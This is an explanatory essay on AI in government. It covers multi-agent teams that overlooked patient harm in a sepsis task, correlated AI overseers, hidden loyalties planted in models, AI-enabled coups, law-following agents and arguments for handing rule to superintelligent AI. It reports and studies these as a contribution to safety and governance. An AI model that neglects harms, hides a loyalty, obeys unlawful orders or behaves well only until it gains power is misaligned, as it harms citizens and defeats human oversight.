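A regulator would probably divide its work among many AI agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine copies of the same model, in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers. One job was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked the agents to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between missing too many cases and overspending.

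Teams of agents caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than single agents did. The gap was 59 percentage points for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, and about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only one and five points for two less capable models. In another task, a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A regulator therefore couldn't predict a team's behavior from tests of one agent or from the team's record on a different task.

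The main cause in the sepsis task was diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it harmed patients, and to fix it if they did notice. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the single agent's advantage in the sepsis task, but less in the news task. In a safety review, one agent might check the data, another the statistics and a third the legal form, without any of them asking whether the model is safe.

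Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to write down the safety requirements for the whole system and appoint a safety lead, an agent responsible for the final result and free to change anyone's work. Either measure alone was less reliable. The combination is close to Caputo's scheme, with the written requirements serving as an intelligible principle and the lead as an accountable official. All the models came from Anthropic, and another AI model classified the agents' behaviour from transcripts, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. The agents were at least trying to cooperate, and they lacked the incentive to copy a colleague's cheating that made rule-breaking spread in Vaid's experiments.

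### When overseer and overseen share a blind spot

A second AI overseer adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. If two overseers each miss 10 per cent of dangerous flaws, 1 per cent of the flaws will get past both when their errors are independent, but about 5 per cent will when their errors have a correlation of 0.44.

Statisticians express this as an effective number of votes. If the errors of *n* judges have an average correlation of ρ, their combined opinion is worth about *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent judges. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a study by Kohli in which nine leading AI judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent ones. That implies a correlation of about 0.44, at which even a hundred judges would be worth only 2.3. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions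 had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, so the three models were worth about 1.2 independent ones.

Buying from different companies may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. A mixture of leading commercial models and models with public weights worked best among the combinations tested. Changing the type of judge may not help much either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and systems built specially for making decisions tended to make the same errors.

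The problem can be worse when the overseer is closely related to the system it examines. MINT's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes an experiment by Fornasiere and colleagues with "activation oracles", models trained to report on what is going on inside another model. The researchers gave one model a fixation on Italian food and another a fixation on military submarines, then built an oracle from each. Each oracle detected the other model's fixation but tended to miss its own. A 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues, cited in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, found that AI evaluators can also recognise output from related models and favour it even when people judge it no better.

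Giving the overseer different information helps. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* found that an AI judge's errors depended more on how it was connected to the task than on which model did the judging. A judge that sees only a safety case must accept the developer's description of the tests, while one that sees the raw results can find a test the developer left out. A regulator may therefore gain more from a legal right to the raw results than from another AI judge.

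### Who checks the checker

If one AI system audits another, something has to audit the auditor, and so on without end. Human governments have the same problem, which adding layers has never solved. They instead arrange their checks roughly in a circle. Courts review agencies, legislatures change the laws that courts apply, voters dismiss legislators, and journalists scrutinize all of them. This works tolerably because the participants have different interests and sources of information. AI auditors with similar training lack that variety, and averaging their judgments will not remove an error they all share.

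The chain can end at a fact that people can verify without trusting any of the systems, such as whether a model broke into a test network. Where there is no such fact, people can recheck a random sample of decisions. If they find no mistakes in 300, they can be about 95 per cent confident that the system errs in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. That would be reassuring for routine compliance reports, but much less so for decisions about releasing models, because one error among thousands could be a catastrophe and the sample would probably not include it.

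Sampling also assumes that people recognise a mistake when they see one. In the TASTE study, researchers who rated proposals separately agreed 53 per cent of the time, little better than chance. Discussion did not raise overall agreement, which was 49 per cent afterwards. Agreement was clearly above chance, at 68 per cent, only for judgements that a researcher still held with strong confidence after discussion. A regulator could therefore ask its human reviewers how sure they are, and refuse to approve a dangerous model when they cannot confidently agree, whatever the AI auditors recommend.

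## How people could lose their hold on a state run by AI

Citizens could lose control of a state even if every AI system in it passed its audits and followed its instructions. People have influence over their government because they vote, and because it can't function without their taxes, work and willingness to obey. Delegating to AI weakens this second kind of influence, even when each act of delegation makes sense. The loss could come gradually, as the state stops needing its people, or suddenly, if a few leaders used an obedient AI workforce to seize power.

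### A state that no longer needs its people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes the slow route, which requires neither a rebellious AI nor a human plotter. It starts from the premise that economies and states serve people fairly well but would not do so automatically. People steer them explicitly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because these systems run on human labour and thought. Pay for labour makes up about 60 per cent of American GDP, and consumer spending about 70 per cent, so the economy consists largely of people making things for one another. The implicit influence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

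A government that lives on taxes from wages gains when its people are educated and employed. If it needs a large army, it has to avoid antagonising the families its soldiers come from. Officials have some freedom in how they apply the law and may refuse an outrageous order. Even a totalitarian regime needs people to staff its security services. Kulveit and colleagues think such needs explain part of the growth of public education and political rights.

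AI could remove these needs one by one. Tax revenue, for example, would give the state less reason to train workers. In an invented case, a training course costs the state €10,000 and raises a worker's pay by €5,000 a year. If the state collects 35 per cent of the increase, it recovers its money in under six years. If AI can do most of the same work and the course raises pay by only €500 a year, the state needs 57 years to recover its money, longer than a career. A finance ministry that considered only revenue would close the course and invest in data centres instead.

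People could lose their hold on the state without anyone intending it. A government that keeps human officials may fall behind rival states that automate, and AI systems are cheaper than officials, work around the clock and do not build power bases of their own. A programme like the UAE's, which aims to move half of federal services to AI agents, can be reasonable at every stage and still make the state less dependent on people.

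Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, culture and the state could just as well make one another worse as correct one another. Companies that replace workers with AI grow richer and can lobby harder against rules that protect jobs. If people get their news and companionship from AI systems, whoever shapes those systems can influence what voters want. A state that taxes AI companies and pays everybody an income makes up for the lost wages, but people who used to fund the government then depend on it.

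In the milder outcome, people are well off and still vote, but the important decisions no longer depend much on what they want. In the extreme outcome, people struggle to afford land and energy because AI-run businesses outbid them.

The most doubtful step in the argument is the claim that a state will stop serving people once it doesn't need their work. Retired people in rich democracies generally receive more from the state than they pay in, and they can't go on strike, yet governments are careful not to offend them because they vote. This suggests that voting can protect people even when the state depends little on their work or taxes. But votes count only if officials, judges and soldiers carry out the result, and AI could replace these people too.

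*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. AI depends on chip factories, power stations and public order, all of which an angry population could disrupt. This might halt the process, but a government could also respond by automating its police sooner.

### What oil states show

Some governments, which political scientists call rentier states, already live on money that their citizens did not earn. Most of them sell oil. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) explains that rulers who can get wealth from natural resources have less reason to provide education or freedom, and that every industry could come to resemble oil if owners of capital can simply rent AI workers.

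If the mechanism is real, oil should make governments less responsive. The evidence is mixed. Masi and Ricciuti (2019) found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly strong democracies did not. Haber and Menaldo (2011) followed countries over a much longer period and found no general tendency for oil to promote dictatorship. Andersen and Ross (2014) replied that the effect appears only after the 1970s, when governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies and kept far more of the profit. If they are right, the harm depends on who receives the money, which is consistent with the mechanism.

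Oil money also doesn't determine how people live. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, says most citizens of oil states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Oman. Eibl and Hertog (2023) compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had about the same oil and gas income, slightly above $8,000 per person a year, and both were under one autocrat for decades. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that such differences arise because rulers who face a credible threat of revolt share the wealth to stay in power.

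Norway's government shares its oil wealth because voters can dismiss it, and Oman's did so because people might have rebelled. AI most directly affects the threat of rebellion. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance and autonomous weapons to let a state predict and stop unrest before it becomes dangerous, so an autocrat with these tools would have less need to share wealth.

The comparison with oil states fails in several places, and the differences could either strengthen or weaken people's hold on the state. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) explains that oil is the easiest industry to tax and that its high initial costs encourage state ownership. AI companies are mostly private, can move some of their computing abroad and must keep investing to stay ahead of competitors, so less of the money may reach the government. That would weaken the rentier effect but leave the government less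 to share out. But an oil state still employs people as soldiers, police and clerks, whereas AI could do much of that work too. Rulers of oil states also have a reason to prepare their people for other work, since oil runs out, while rulers who rely on AI would face no such deadline.

### A coup without accomplices

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Members got into the building anyway and voted within hours to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it credited the vote partly to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

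Today, anyone who wants to seize power needs many accomplices, and some of the people they approach will refuse, stall or reveal the plan. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this protection, even in established democracies, by letting a very small group seize power with almost no human help.

Most directly, a head of state or military commander could replace personnel with AI systems loyal only to him or her. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, call agents that will break the law for their principals "AI henchmen". The threat of prison doesn't deter such an agent, which would obey the law only to keep its principal out of trouble. In the die-roll experiments described earlier, GPT-4 obeyed dishonest instructions about twice as often as people did, which suggests that this worry is reasonable, though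 newer models may refuse more. Workers outside government can also make a coup unprofitable through a general strike, but a strike achieves little if AI does most of the work.

A system's loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company might have a model trained to serve them while behaving normally in every test, then sell it to the army. *AI Integrity* (2026) points out that sabotage is fairly easy to detect because it makes a system perform worse. A system with a hidden loyalty, however, can perform perfectly until the day of the coup. Davidson and colleagues add that AI systems that help build their successors could pass the loyalty on.

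People could lose their hold on the state if only a few had access to the most capable systems. A small group inside a company or a ministry might have the equivalent of thousands of expert strategists, hackers and weapons designers, none of whom would leak its plans. The group could use them to gain influence for months before doing anything that looked like a coup.

The preparations might look responsible. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues note that states have used emergencies to extend their powers past normal democratic checks. For example, after a series of bombings, a parliament might put automated police units under the president's direct command for 90 days. On the 89th day, the president could order the units to keep parliament closed so it can't vote to take them back.

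Nobody has yet carried out a coup of this kind, so the argument that one could happen rests on reasoning about how coups succeed and what AI could do. The argument is strongest for countries that automate the use of force. While people still drive the tanks and guard the parliament, a leader has to persuade or deceive them, however good the leader's software is. Ministries that gradually replace officials with AI to save money also make a sudden coup easier, because they leave fewer people who might refuse to go along with it.

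### AI that refuses unlawful orders

One way to reduce the danger of an obedient AI workforce is to limit its obedience. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI agents in government should be loyal to their principals only within the law. A law-following agent would refuse illegal orders and would also refuse to use illegal means to carry out lawful ones.

O'Keefe and colleagues want restraints built into AI officials, because punishment after the event would restrain them even less than it restrains human officials. In their example, a prisoner must take medicine every day for a month to avoid permanent damage to their eyesight. The warden, angry about a rude remark, forges a doctor's note to stop the medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight is damaged. In the United States, the prisoner can sue a human warden for violating a constitutional right, and the state will usually pay. If the warden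 is an AI agent, the prisoner may be unable to sue anybody. The agent is not a "person" under the relevant statute, the medical staff may not be liable because the agent deceived them, and the state may be immune.

One proposal for law-following AI would bar AI agents from sensitive government posts unless tests showed that they follow the law rigorously. Courts could cancel orders from lawless agents, and the government could run its agents only on chips that reject uncertified agents. Participants at a 2025 workshop on the proposal disagreed about whether lawsuits would be enough to control private companies' agents. Few disputed that the threat of liability would deter AI agents within government less than it deters human officials (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*).

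The law has an advantage over a company's own list of values, because elected legislatures made much of it and courts can settle what it means. But at least one company has already written a rule based on its own values. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic intends its Claude models to behave, and the company uses the text in training. As *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* recounts, it tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

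That rule addresses the danger from AI companies' leaders, but Anthropic can rewrite it or train another model without it. An article in Lawfare raises a related objection to calling the document a constitution. It argues that a real constitution protects the ruled by limiting the ruler's power, which Anthropic's does not set out to do. An expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026) adds that the text never mentions human rights by name, although the 2023 version referred to the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

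Requiring AI agents to follow the law also leaves a gap, because a leader who controls the legislature can change the law first. In March 1933, after the police had arrested many of the members who would have voted against it, the German parliament passed an act that let Hitler's government make laws without parliament. An agent that checked only whether the act had enough votes would have obeyed it. Judging whether the vote was free would have been much harder, and that judgement is dangerous to leave to software.

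Strictness also causes problems. People dislike perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as speed limits, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that legal systems need some disobedience to develop. In war, an autonomous weapon that wrongly refuses to attack a lawful target could get soldiers on its own side killed. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore suggest starting with the laws that matter most, such as core constitutional and criminal law.

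### Who decides what the law is

Coups often happen when the law is in dispute. Suppose a president loses an election, declares the result invalid under a vague emergency statute and orders the interior ministry's AI agents to stop the handover. The government's lawyers call the order lawful, while the opposition calls it a crime.

The agents could follow their own reading of the statute. They might read it well, but they might also reach a conclusion that no court would accept and act on it in every office at once. Someone would also have to decide whether they should follow a statute's words or its purpose, which human judges disagree about.

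The agents could instead accept the government's reading of the law. American presidents can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, usually through the Justice Department. If the agents had to accept these interpretations, the safeguard would fail in the case it exists for. If Congress told the agents not to accept them, Congress might intrude on the president's constitutional authority. O'Keefe and colleagues leave this question open.

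Predicting what a court would decide seems better, because it ties the agents to a human authority. The prediction would have to exclude improper influences, so that an agent could not treat an act as lawful because it could bribe the judge or expect a pardon. But courts never rule on many of the rules that bind a government. When they do, a single judge's ruling could change the behaviour of every agent in the country, which would put enormous pressure on that judge. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes to a panel of trial judges chosen at random from across the country.

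The agents have to do something while a panel deliberates. In this example, freezing everything would give the defeated president the delay he or she asked for. It would be safer to have the agents continue the ordinary handover procedure until the judges rule. A legislature would have to write such defaults in advance, and it can't foresee every crisis.

### Several suppliers, audits and human posts

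Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. This is a good defence against secret loyalties. Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, but they are much less likely to be secretly loyal to the same executive. It does little against a head of state who openly commands all the systems, because each would receive the same order from the same legitimate customer. Having several suppliers would then help only if at least one system refused the order.

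Auditors could look for hidden loyalties and check who can change a system's instructions. Davidson and colleagues also want more people outside an AI company to have access to its strongest systems and to know what they can do, so that no small group has them to itself. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest requiring developers to disclose which laws their agents must follow and how reliably they do so. But the most dangerous systems are military, and governments keep those secret. A parliament could appoint auditors with security clearance, but citizens would then have to trust the auditors. Current methods also can't guarantee that a system that behaves well in tests has no hidden loyalty.

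The remaining option is to keep people in posts where their refusal would matter. O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that a broad ban on government AI would be wise, since it would mean giving up better services, leave officials unable to supervise private AI systems and put the country behind its rivals. A narrower rule could require people only for ordering the use of force, making arrests, certifying elections and approving changes to the systems used for these tasks. The state could then automate most services without weakening this check on its power.

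The number of people in command matters as well as the posts they hold. If each officer independently has a 5 per cent chance of refusing an unlawful order, at least one refusal is almost certain among 200 officers, but the chance is only 23 per cent among five. A leader can also choose five people for their loyalty far more easily than 200. A state that keeps only a few humans in command should therefore give each of them a veto, appoint them through different bodies and make them hard to dismiss. They would need information from sources besides the AI system they are supposed to restrain.

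### Whether voters can keep control

Critics of the gradual argument think it underrates democratic politics. *How to Count AIs* (2026) contends that the remedies are mainly political, because people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. A majority that loses its wages would have good reason to tax the companies that replaced it. It could also own part of them through a public fund like the one that holds Norway's oil money, which is now worth more than $300,000 per inhabitant.

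Institutions have also adapted to great economic changes before. Industrialisation gave factory owners enormous power, but workers later won the vote, trade unions and public insurance. The reply is that workers won these partly because factory owners needed their labour. Kulveit and colleagues see taxes and limits on AI mostly as stopgaps, because the more a rule reduces wealth, the more companies and countries will gain by evading it. They concede that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

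Since 1982 Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut the following year. Residents' share of the oil money thus depended on the government's goodwill, as Kulveit and colleagues would expect. But voters still had a way to respond, and in 2018 they elected a new governor who had promised to restore the full amount.

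AI may strengthen citizens too. It could give tenants and small firms legal help that only large companies can afford today, and let journalists search millions of public records for abuses. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest AI delegates that would argue for a person's interests faster than the person could. The state and the largest companies would have more computing power, but citizens don't need to match it to find a forged document or organise a campaign. They need access to capable systems that the government can't switch off, and courts that will still hear their cases.

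The critics' greatest difficulty is timing. *Position* argues that governments should pass AI taxes before they lose their reasons to care for citizens. Rules about who commands automated police should also come early, because a parliament can impose them easily while human officers still guard its building. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP and its role in the courts and security services. A government could also track the share of its revenue that comes from people's work, and strengthen legal protections for voters as that share falls.

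## Whether to hand the highest decisions to superintelligent AI

People could also choose to hand control of a state to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, because they expect it to govern better than they do. *Types of Handoff to AIs* (Kokotajlo, 2026) divides such transfers into two kinds. In a decision-handoff, AI systems decide by themselves, or people approve whatever the systems recommend. In a trust-handoff, AI systems become able to do their owners ruinous harm, and the owners rely on them not to.

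A government can hand over decisions without handing over much trust, or trust without decisions. Suppose the roads ministry has AI write its payment software while officials still choose every contractor. The officials have kept the decisions, but they have handed over trust because the AI could have hidden a flaw that lets it divert money. Or suppose a city lets an AI system time its traffic lights, while separate hardware prevents two crossing streets from getting a green light together. The system makes thousands of decisions that nobody checks, but the city has handed over little trust because the worst the system can cause is a traffic jam.

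Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, is mainly concerned with much larger cases. In his group's scenario *AI 2027*, thousands of copies of one model guard an AI company's network and design their own successor. Executives and politicians still argue and give orders, but the AI could already take over. He finds it hard to imagine the reverse at that scale, where AI makes all of society's important decisions but controls prevent it from seizing power.

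A decision-handoff can happen even while humans keep formal authority. Kokotajlo compares this to a child king who trusts his grand vizier. The king's word is law, but anyone who wants to know whether the kingdom will go to war should study the vizier. Even a trustworthy vizier may be the wrong one to appoint. Similarly, a nonprofit's board might reject a candidate for chief executive who would never lie to it and would leave when dismissed, because the candidate wants to take the organisation in a different direction.

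Kokotajlo expects AI companies and governments to hand over trust too early, while the risks are still high, and decisions too late, when human approval mostly slows things down. One commenter called the idea of a trust handoff slippery, since a company's employees could destroy it if they all acted together, yet nobody says the shareholders have handed over trust. This is a good reason not to treat the handoff as a single event with a date. Separating trust from decisions is still useful, because a government can truthfully say that people make every decision even if AI builds and guards all the computers they depend on.

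### The case for morally reflective AI rulers

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, argues for handing over both. It starts from three advantages AI could have over human rulers. Developers can aim for virtue when they build an AI, whereas human evolution had no such aim. A superintelligent system would understand hard problems better, such as how to divide resources in space without ruinous competition. And it could decide fast enough to keep up with technology that other AI systems are developing.

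These advantages might support only AI advisers, so the essay's case for AI rulers also depends on the claim that people would ignore the advice when it mattered most. People who conclude that eating meat is wrong rarely stop eating it, and Bentham's Bulldog expects voters to be no more receptive if an AI told them to take wild animal suffering seriously. On this view, letting people veto a wiser AI's decisions would be like letting a beginner veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves.

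The comparison with chess works only if everyone agrees on what counts as winning. A beginner and Carlsen both want checkmate, but a voter who rejects an AI's plan for wild animals may understand the plan fully and have a different goal.

To deal with such disagreement, the essay proposes putting a morally reflective AI in charge, one that would study moral arguments and change its priorities when it found good reasons to. It would pursue objective moral truths if there are any. Otherwise, it would seek a compromise among the views people would hold after careful reflection, weighted by how many would hold each. Bentham's Bulldog opposes AI that preserves 21st-century values, because almost every earlier society accepted something that later ones found monstrous.

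Population ethics shows how much could depend on getting the answer right. Totalists hold that the best population is the one with the greatest total welfare, even if each life is only slightly good. Critical-level theorists hold that an extra life improves the world only if its welfare exceeds some threshold. A future designed by critical-level theorists might achieve about 1 per cent of the possible value by totalist standards, while the totalists' ideal future might be worse than nothing by critical-level standards.

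The author guesses that a future built on a reasonable compromise would have less than 10 per cent of the value of the best one. If people keep control, the author expects that nobody will steer the future by moral values, and guesses that such a future would have less than 10 per cent of the value of the compromise. Most of the value would belong to digital minds, conscious beings that run on computers and could vastly outnumber humans. Someone who doubts that such minds are possible, or that creating happy beings is as important as helping existing ones, has much less reason to accept the argument.

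Bentham's Bulldog sets six conditions for handing over most critical decisions:

- Alignment: there is strong evidence that the systems are not scheming, either from good behaviour when they had a real chance to misbehave or from study of their internal workings.
- Philosophical aptitude: the systems want to find moral truths and reason about them well. Philosophers could judge whether they do so better than the best humans.
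- No lock-in: the systems remain willing to revise their values.
- Coherence: their preferences are stable and change only for good reasons, which is not yet true of current models.
- Intelligence: they far surpass people at the decisions they will make.
- Testing: they have done well at less important work, such as running a company, and people have spent a period making major decisions in consultation with them.

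The transfer could happen in stages. One route is to give digital minds political rights, after which they would win most votes because they would outnumber humans. The essay favours a compromise in which humans would keep the solar system and AI would decide what to do with the rest of the universe. Most people have no plans for distant galaxies, so they would lose little. But a system able to develop those galaxies could probably also break the agreement, so humans would have to rely on the AI to keep it.

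### What readers objected to

Some readers questioned whether anyone could test for philosophical aptitude. Examiners can check the answers in a mathematics paper, but philosophers disagree about the right answers in population ethics. Bentham's Bulldog suggests establishing that an AI is good at philosophy and then asking it whether objective moral truths exist, but the first step requires the same test those readers questioned. Even in AI safety research, where experts share far more assumptions, the researchers in the TASTE study often disagreed about which proposals were good.

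Another reader saw a conflict between two of the conditions. If an AI is aligned with human values, it is unclear why it would adopt a morality that humans reject. If it does adopt one, people have a ruler whose aims they never approved. The essay compares this to handing the world to future generations, whose values will also differ from ours. The comparison works for disagreement over values, but children grow up among the people they will replace and depend on them for years, and no company can rewrite all their values overnight.

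The objection that readers pressed hardest was based on that last possibility. A company that can alter an AI's values could present a virtuous system, wait for the transfer and then take control of it. Voting rights for digital minds would make this easier. In a country with 50 million human voters, a company that could run 60 million copies of its model would have a majority. Bentham's Bulldog replied that a system under such control would not be virtuous, so the argument would not recommend handing power to it. This preserves the principle, but a society would still have to make sure that nobody kept a means of controlling the system.

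The essay proposes guarding against power grabs either through an international project to build the ruling AI or by requiring leading models from several companies to agree on a plan. Requiring agreement would help more against one dishonest company than against a mistake that all the models share.

### How much alignment is enough

People routinely delegate to agents whose aims differ somewhat from their own, such as financial advisers who charge more than their clients would like. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) works out mathematically when this is sensible. In its model, a human decides whether to delegate to an AI without being sure what the AI believes or wants. The human and the AI each choose whatever they expect to be best by their own values.

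If the principal and the agent share the same values, the principal should be willing to delegate every possible decision only if she totally trusts the agent's beliefs, meaning that if she learns the agent expects some quantity to be at least *t*, she must come to expect at least *t* herself. In symbols, E<sub>P</sub>[*X* | E<sub>A</sub>(*X*) ≥ *t*] ≥ *t* for every quantity *X* and threshold *t*, where E<sub>P</sub> is the principal's expectation and E<sub>A</sub> the agent's. If their values may differ, she must also be confident that whenever she would prefer one action to another, knowing what the agent believes and wants, the agent would prefer it too, which amounts to near-perfect alignment.

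Delegating a limited set of decisions requires much less. A badly aligned agent can still be worth using if it is accurate enough, or if it can do useful things that the principal can't.

Giving AI the highest decisions looks more like the first case, because nobody can list in advance every problem that a ruler will face. The theorem doesn't quite rule out doing so, because it concerns whether delegation is at least as good on every single problem, and a society might accept worse decisions on a few problems in return for better ones on average. But Herrmann and colleagues point out that a more capable agent also changes which problems arise, for example by entering high-stakes negotiations at machine speed. A good average on today's problems may therefore be a poor guide to how the agent would rule.

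Nobody can yet confirm near-perfect alignment in a superintelligent system. Good behaviour is weak evidence, because a system that wanted power would have reason to behave well until it got it. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that alignment must come first, but expects people to be able to verify it fairly soon after advanced AI arrives, both because tools for examining AI are improving and because a hostile superintelligence would already have killed or disempowered everyone. The second reason is unconvincing, because a hostile system might be waiting to be given authority before it acts.

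A mistake might also be permanent. The essay rightly answers that leaving power with humans can be irreversible too, since people have locked in harmful institutions for centuries. But the risk is greater with a superintelligent ruler, which might need nobody's cooperation and last indefinitely. Human rulers die, quarrel and depend on other people, so even a bad human regime leaves openings for change.

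### The dispute of November 2026

These arguments became a public quarrel among AI companies in November 2026. On 22 November, after a mathematical breakthrough at Anthropic, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". He added, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, that a future in which people have more agency would probably require the whole industry to leave its "default path". Earlier that month, Sam Altman had said that curing cancer in exchange for "all agency and control and voice in the future" would be "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*.

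Neither man named Anthropic, but the news site Axios did on 25 November. Citing unnamed sources, Mills (2026) wrote in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that rival executives were resisting an idea common at Anthropic, that people should let superintelligent AI make some of their decisions. The article later makes a narrower claim, citing people familiar with internal discussions who described a consensus among some employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to such systems. Axios did not name these employees or say how many there were. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often argued publicly for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

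The reported view combines a prediction with a recommendation. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, describes a widespread and mostly unspoken expectation that competition will push owners to let AI run their companies and that human primacy will end. His essay, OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, gives his own views rather than the company's. He told Axios that the expectation is extremely common in AI safety circles and that only some of those who hold it think the outcome would be good. An Anthropic employee who expects AI to rule may therefore dread it.

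Amodei answered the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering free will and describing giving governance to AI as "a terrible idea". His main argument, in the statement reproduced by NDTV Profit, compares governance by AI with autocracy. For millennia, he wrote, supporters of autocracy have claimed that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. He doubts this, but thinks that even if it were true, no society should trade legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He wrote that this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI".

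The historical part of the comparison is that autocrats usually serve themselves, and their claims to superior judgement have a poor record. This is a good reason to distrust similar claims for AI, although an AI that had passed years of demanding tests would have better evidence behind it than any king had. The principled part is that a people should rule itself even if this leads to somewhat worse outcomes, which doesn't depend on such evidence. Bentham's Bulldog would reply that the outcomes could be far worse and that most of the harm would fall on digital minds with no vote. Amodei's "never" rules out weighing self-government against that harm. Most democrats already accept this when the stakes are more ordinary, but few people would defend it if self-government meant certain extinction.

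In a New York Times essay, translated into Bulgarian as *Изкуственият интелект може да ни направи по-богати от всякога*, Ezra Klein uses a thought experiment to test how much people value control. Americans can press a button that would make China so dominant that they would hardly understand what was happening in science, the economy or world politics. In return they would get new medicines, cheap energy and more wealth than ever, but they could never take control back. Many who would refuse evidently want more from politics than good results. But some might refuse only because they distrust the Chinese government, and they could still accept the same offer from an AI they trusted.

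Ball defends human control on other grounds. In a Harvard lecture recounted in The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, he argued that people built civilisation and are therefore entitled to keep running it. The Salient agrees with his conclusion but criticises him for saying too little about which human values make this control worth defending.

Amodei's earlier remarks are harder to classify. In a New York Times interview in February 2026, he said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. Mills also quotes him as saying that there will be many cases where people want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research projects and order humans around. In his November statement, he defended another remark, that democracies might one day need fully autonomous weapons,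 by noting that Anthropic had refused to let its current models be used in them. He did not mention his remark about life-critical cases.

The remark and the denial are consistent if Amodei meant tasks such as driving. But a hospital system that decides who gets the last intensive-care bed performs a life-critical task and also governs people. Amodei acknowledged countless hard cases and said no single decision-maker should settle them all.

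Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports that he also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with him about the slogans, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* goes further than either of them, arguing that a democratic process would begin by asking whether to build such AI at all, a decision the companies have already made for everyone else.

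Almost everyone in this dispute was discussing whether to hand decisions to AI, while people were already handing it trust. The Straits Times reports that, according to Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's code in September, and each version speeds up work on the next. Amodei wrote that Anthropic does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build new frontier models without meaningful human supervision or understanding. By Kokotajlo's definition, how far Anthropic has handed over trust depends on whether its staff would notice if Claude sabotaged that code.

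### Handing off now or waiting

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows which of these disagreements matter most for timing. Suppose rule by an aligned AI has a value of 100 and rule by a misaligned one has a value of zero. If society hands off now, there is an 80 per cent chance that the system is aligned, so the expected value is 80. If society waits ten years, there is a 10 per cent chance of a disaster in the meantime, such as a war or a takeover by somebody else's AI, which also counts as zero. Otherwise, it hands off to a system that is 95 per cent likely to be aligned. The expected value of waiting is therefore 0.9 × 0.95 × 100, or 85.5.

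| Assumptions | Aligned if handed off now | Disaster while waiting | Aligned if handed off later | Value of acting now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 80% | 10% | 95% | 80 | 85.5 |
| Waiting is more dangerous | 80% | 20% | 95% | 80 | 76 |
| Same danger, less reliable AI today | 60% | 20% | 95% | 60 | 76 |
| Starting case, but little is learned | 80% | 10% | 85% | 80 | 76.5 |

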